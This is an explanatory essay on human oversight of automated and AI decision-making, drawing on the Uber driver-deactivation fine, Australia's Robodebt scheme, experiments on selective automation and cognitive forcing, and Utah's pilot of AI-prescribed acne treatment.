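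Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently. Drivers with blocked accounts couldn't earn anything through Uber. The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

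The software flagged a driver for suspected fraud if, for example, the driver appeared to have taken a needless detour to raise the fare, or to have accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger who asked for a different route. A reviewer could have asked the driver before blocking the account. But CNIL, the French authority, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first.

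Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But that figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud, and the Dutch authority has not published a total.

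An earlier case gives some reason to doubt that Uber's human reviews achieved much. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

Uber has a better argument on the temporary suspensions, because fraud can continue while a case waits for a reviewer. Banks freeze cards automatically for the same reason. But a bank customer still has the money when the card is unfrozen, while a driver who gets an account back after three days has lost three days' income unless Uber pays compensation. A company that wants to suspend people before reviewing their cases could offer to cover the losses of those it wrongly suspends, which would also give it a reason to make fewer mistakes.

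The fine doesn't compensate anyone either, because the money goes to the Dutch state. The decision also came six years after the complaint. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. The fine may do more for future drivers, because it makes illegal automation expensive. It is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the maximum. Its deterrent effect depends partly on the appeal, however. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then.

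### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian welfare program that ran from 2015 to 2019, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money, many of them for debts they did not owe. Officials had previously checked apparent discrepancies themselves, and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. The number of discrepancies the agency pursued rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

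This looked efficient because the government counted only its own time and money. Suppose an official needs two hours to get pay records from an employer, while a former waiter needs eight hours to get them from a restaurant that has closed. Making the waiter do it saves the agency two hours but quadruples the time the work takes. If the waiter gives up and pays a debt they don't owe, the agency may record the payment as a further saving.

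In the end the government didn't save money either. In November 2019 it conceded in Deanna Amato's test case in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had demanded from her. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, put the scheme's net cost to the government at more than half a billion Australian dollars. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts.

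Adding a human reviewer to each case would not necessarily have prevented this. The arithmetic was usually correct, but the averaging rule was flawed. A reviewer whose job was to check that the computer had applied the rule properly would have approved the debts. To protect recipients, reviewers would have needed the authority to reject the rule.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green surveys 41 policies from several countries and argues that oversight requirements can make matters worse. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without a person, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful, for instance through training and explanations.

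Green first objects that all of these policies depend on abilities that people have mostly failed to show in experiments. An overseer has to recognise which of the machine's recommendations are wrong. People generally do this badly, and telling them to exercise judgement doesn't give them the ability. Explanations of the recommendations don't reliably help either, and can make people more willing to accept bad advice.

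His second objection is that the requirement can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or biased algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. If the person can't catch the errors, the public gets the harmful system along with false reassurance about it. Blame also moves from the agency and the vendor to the overseer, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

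Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

A later experiment supports the first objection. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. This is worrying for anyone relying on Article 14 to prevent discrimination, because people like these will do the overseeing. However, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, such bias is hard to notice one case at a time.

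The field evidence is more mixed than Green's first objection suggests. Discretion mostly did harm in the bail courts but seems to have helped in child protection in Allegheny County and Colorado. These results count against assuming that oversight never works. They also fit Green's demand for evidence in each case, because nobody could have told from the rules alone which offices would oversee their algorithms well.

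### Review when someone objects

Green's objections apply mostly to people who routinely check a machine's output. Someone who hears an appeal has an easier job, because the person appealing can point out what went wrong, as Professor Glotz would by mentioning his broken leg. People who know they have been wronged are also more likely to appeal, so a larger share of the cases the reviewer sees are mistakes.

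Suppose that software suspends 1,000 drivers for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer recognises three quarters of the innocent drivers but mistakes one in five of the guilty ones for innocent. If 60 of the innocent drivers and 90 of the guilty ones appeal, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Review every suspension | Review only on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 1,000 | 150 |
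| Innocent drivers reinstated | 75 | 45 |
| Guilty drivers reinstated | 180 | 18 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 (900 with no review) | 795 | 927 |

The same reviewer makes decisions less accurate when checking every case but more accurate when hearing appeals. Reviewing every case reinstates 30 more innocent drivers than hearing appeals does, but also 162 more guilty ones. It is therefore the better policy if wrongly suspending an innocent driver is more than 5.4 times as bad as reinstating a guilty one. Reviewers would presumably do better if they first asked every driver for an explanation, but they would need more time.

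Appeals leave out people who don't use them. In the example, 40 innocent drivers never appeal, and the figure could easily be higher. Nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to survey research the Dutch authority published in April 2026. Others may know but lack the time or confidence to use the right. If the people least able to complain are also those whose circumstances the model handles worst, an appeal system could look accurate on average while failing them.

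Defenders of human review can also argue that it is worth having even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. Someone has to give the person decided about an answer and take responsibility for it, and a successful challenge can expose a fault that affects many others. The rulings on SCHUFA and on the Austrian phone contract each began with one person's complaint and now apply across the EU.

But Robodebt had an appeal system too. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that the government couldn't establish a debt by averaging income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed his rulings nor stopped the scheme. The people who had appealed no longer had to pay, but others kept receiving demands calculated in the same way for two more years. The agency didn't have to apply Carney's reasoning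 to anyone else. This differs from the failure of ability that Green describes, because Carney was competent and independent and got the law right. For review to protect people who never appeal, an agency needs to publish the results and correct every case with the same fault.

### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. The options differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it would let the reviewer understand their situation and partly because it seemed to give them the best chance of winning. Because people's views depended partly on their expected chance of winning, their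 preference for human reviewers doesn't show that humans are more accurate.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested human oversight separately from the right to contest a decision in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They described loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the algorithm, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made the decision seem fairer. Explanations made participants feel better informed. The study could have missed a small effect because it spread so few participants over several versions, and people who needed the loan might have answered differently.

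Both results suggest that people subject to these decisions care more about being able to reach someone who can change the outcome than about having a person somewhere in the process. This is consistent with Bambauer and Risch's survey, in which most people chose the more accurate decision-maker, human or machine, when they knew the error rates. Some of Yurrita and colleagues' participants also worried that human involvement would slow decisions down. A suspended driver would have the same worry, because a careful three-week review costs three weeks' income even if the driver wins.

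## Can a system be designed to keep both?

People who want to reach someone who can change a decision may not need that person to have handled the case from the start. Careful human attention is scarce, but a designer can choose which cases get it, as well as what advice the decision-maker sees and when.

### Giving people the cases the machine is unsure of

Suppose an office uses selective automation for 1,000 cases and the machine is confident about 600 of them.

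| Right decisions | 600 confident cases | 400 other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 582 | 240 | 822 |
| Person alone | 480 | 300 | 780 |
| Machine decides the 600, person decides the 400 | 582 | 300 | 882 |

The split gets 60 more cases right than the machine alone, even though the person is less accurate overall, because the person does better on the cases that are hard for the machine. Nobody has to combine two opinions on the same case, a task people did badly on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

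*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted its estimates against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

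In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate $x$. At each level of $x$, the researchers measured how often people were right, which they call $V(x)$. The AI alone would be right with probability $x$ if it answered "true" and $1-x$ if it answered "false". The best accuracy available at that level is therefore

$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\}.$$

When the AI's estimate was $x = 0.5$, the AI was no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was close to 0 or 1, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI. The best policy was to let people decide when the estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69 and let the AI decide otherwise.

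People went wrong on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. (The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment seemed instead to give the AI too little weight.)

In the second stage, 2,000 people each worked under five arrangements. The table also shows the AI alone for comparison, and it counts statements the AI decided as taking no human time.

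| Arrangement | Right | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see a rough version with three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
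| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Showing people the estimate raised accuracy by 3.4 points when they decided everything, but by only 0.2 points under selective automation, a gain that could easily be chance. The AI had already decided the statements on which its estimate was most useful. An estimate of 45% or 60% barely helps anyone decide, and people's accuracy hardly varied within that range. The best possible statistical rule for combining people's answers with the AI's estimates would have been right 75.3% of the time, so combining them better could have improved accuracy only a little.

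In this experiment, having a person decide every statement lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the human time. That loss of accuracy will probably grow. Agarwal and colleagues predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Selective automation would add only 0.4 points, with people deciding 14% of the statements, down from 46%. If people decided every statement with Sol's estimates in view, accuracy would be 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. They also concern amateurs checking facts that anyone can look up, so they are weak evidence about decisions made by a social worker who has just spoken to the family.

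The finding that showing the estimate does no harm may not apply everywhere either. It rests on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In their model, people count shared evidence twice. If the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and if the overlap is high, either the person or the AI should always decide alone. The fact-checkers' unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), whereas the radiologists and their AI had examined the same image. When nobody has measured the overlap, dividing the cases without showing people the estimate looks like the safer choice, because it gives up almost nothing if the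 overlap is low and avoids double counting if it is high.

### What the split does to agency

In the example, the person decides 40% of the cases. They have real authority over those, and if they don't see a recommendation, they have to act on their own reasons. They have no say in the other 60%, and because nobody reviews those decisions, the right to appeal becomes more important for the people affected.

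The person also stops seeing the easy cases, where they learned what an ordinary case looks like. A loan officer who sees only borderline files may forget how a sound business differs from a doubtful one. If the person's accuracy on the 400 hard cases fell from 75% to 60%, the advantage of the split would disappear.

Another version lets the person choose what to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice and shows that the best system to hand work to may not be the most accurate one overall. In the paper's example, people always book business flights themselves because their employer's rules are hard to explain to an AI agent. The agent's designer should then concentrate on personal trips, even if the agent gets worse at business ones. Letting people choose leaves them more control than dividing the work according to the machine's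 confidence. But the model assumes that people know how well the system does on each kind of case, and the researchers tested it only in computer simulations.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Other designs leave every decision with a person and try to improve how the person uses the advice. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt people before they settle on an answer. Some AI systems use similar interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces their use to these practices.

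*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap, which was right 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and some worked without AI.

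| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them better at resisting bad advice, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point improvement on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1 point, which suggests that participants also rejected more good advice. This trade-off is worthwhile if following a bad recommendation does more damage than ignoring a good one, as it might when a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a dangerous drug.

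Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), though their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again didn't differ significantly. The more people liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. An employer who chose a system by staff satisfaction could end up with a worse one, and the same caution applies to the popularity of adjustable algorithms. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking found the best complete swap 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For those who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

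People who judge a case before seeing the advice still shift towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first by themselves and then with an AI's estimate. If the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the expert's final answer was about 4 points higher, or nearly 5 under time pressure. This happened whether the AI's estimate was better or worse than the expert's own. To find out how much judging first helps, researchers would need to compare these experts with others who saw the AI's estimate from the start.

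The design also saves no labour on the case, because the person does the whole job before the machine contributes anything. The Swedish breast-screening programme, whose radiologists also judged first, had enough radiologist time for this because it had dropped most second readings.

### Advice aimed at people's mistakes

A machine's best prediction isn't always the most useful advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) showed this with a hiring game played by 1,083 people. Each player decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. The player knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the personality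 type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

The standard algorithm followed the rule that would be most accurate if it decided alone, which was to hire every type except A. A second algorithm ignored the engineers, because players already knew to hire them, and gave the best advice for everyone else. Its advice differed only for type E, which it recommended rejecting.

| Advice | Right decisions |
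|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, with no advice on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Advice aimed at the jobs players found hard | 81.6% |
| Aimed advice, with none on types B and C | 80.1% |

The aimed advice would have been less accurate than the standard advice if everyone had followed it, since it told players to reject some good engineers. But players mostly overrode it for engineers and used it where they were unsure. Players and the algorithm together did better than either could have done alone, which is called synergy. A perfectly rational player would have done best with the last version in the table, but real players did no better with it than with the simpler aimed advice, perhaps because it was harder to understand.

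Of the 961 players who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefit was clear only among those who answered every question correctly. The researchers also knew exactly what the players knew, whereas a designer in a real company would have to use past decisions to learn where managers go wrong. The selective labels problem makes that difficult in hiring.

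The players kept the final say over every applicant, and the researchers told them how the advice worked. This openness matters for agency because a manager who took "don't hire" as the machine's best guess about an engineer would be acting on a false belief, even if the company's results improved. Agarwal and colleagues considered a similar design for fact-checking, in which the AI would exaggerate its estimates because people tend to give them too little weight. They warn that the benefit might wear off once people noticed the exaggeration.

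### Practice without the machine

None of these designs guarantees that people will still be able to do the job unaided in five years. The obvious protection is to schedule some work without the machine. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating aided and unaided work and making the unaided tasks gradually harder, but didn't test this. Doctors did alternate in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies, but the results conflicted, and neither study compared different amounts of unaided work.

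Under selective automation, it is easy to estimate how many correct decisions are lost by giving the person practice. Suppose the office in the example also sends the person 60 of the machine's 600 confident cases, chosen at random. The machine would have got about 58 of them right and the person gets 48 right, so the total falls from 882 to about 872. However, the person keeps seeing ordinary cases, and the office gets a current measure of unaided ability and a check on whether the machine's confidence is still justified. The office could avoid most of the ten extra mistakes by comparing the two answers afterwards and asking a colleague to settle any disagreement, though that takes more time.

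For people who are still learning, the design of the assistant may matter more than the schedule. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 704 people fraction problems to practise, then a test without AI. Most could use an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached with general guidance or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer.

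The feedback roughly halved the odds that a participant would request a full answer. It raised the odds of getting a test question right by 51%, which would take someone from 60% right to about 69%. Participants who got feedback did about as well on the test as people who had practised without AI. The feedback seems to have worked by weakening a habit. After taking one full answer, participants took another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

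The points made people use the assistant less but had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test results. Full answers still made up most requests. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points gave people a reason to avoid help without showing them which help was worth having.

This result is encouraging for agency because the feedback withheld nothing and left the choice with the learner. But using the assistant without feedback didn't significantly lower test scores, possibly because fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for a full answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback improves learning with AI than that it prevents a loss of skill. The test also came straight after a short practice session.

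Designers could also delay the system's help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests asking users for a first attempt, withholding help for a while and giving partial hints. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes a method for shared control of physical tasks, such as performance driving, in which the machine adjusts its help according to both how much the person can learn and how well the task is going.

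### Acne prescriptions in Utah

An organisation can also hand over authority in stages, as the machine builds a track record. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne medicine to new patients. For the pilot, Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the system chooses from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes some patients, such as those who are pregnant.

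| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| From then on | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The pilot therefore starts with a human in the loop and moves to delegation after 100 patients. That is enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If none of the 100 got a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients with no harmful prescriptions, it could still be 0.6%. Monthly spot checks would be slow to catch a fault that appeared later. If the system treated 300 patients a month and prescribed badly for one in 200, physicians who checked 30 prescriptions a month would find a bad one about every seven months.

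That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can also see whether the treatment is working. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who aren't improving move to a human clinician. The company must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for bail or child protection, where some mistakes are never discovered.

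Nolla must also tell the state how often its system agrees with the reviewing physicians. That figure will be more informative if the physicians choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, since otherwise agreement may only mean that they went along with it. In a related pilot, a company called Legion must reach a set level of agreement before review requirements are relaxed. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement on the first 250 prescription renewal requests, which physicians review in advance, and over 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion's patients can ask for a human review at any time, so they keep some control even after routine checks become less frequent.

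An AI's record can also get worse, so it should be possible to take authority back from it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organisation that gives an AI recommendation a weight $\alpha$ and an independently tested alternative the remaining $1-\alpha$. The AI's weight rises or falls with its checked results, and doesn't rise just because the AI reports more confidence. In simulations, this method did better than simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or fragile. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that moved quickly back to the alternative did better. Dixon tested the model only in simulations and on past market data.

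Physicians have gained more say over the pilots, but only after protesting. When Utah let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions, the state's Medical Licensing Board objected that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter of concern in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept that pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met with the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose now oversees the reviews.

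Patients gain a cheaper option, since the app costs about $5 a month plus the medicine, while a dermatologist visit is typically $150 to $300. The company hopes dermatologists will spend more time on serious conditions such as melanoma, but trainees might see fewer of the simple cases they learn from. Responsibility is less clear. HealthDay reports that every prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. Once the spot checks begin, that clinician could be blamed for a prescription no physician had seen.
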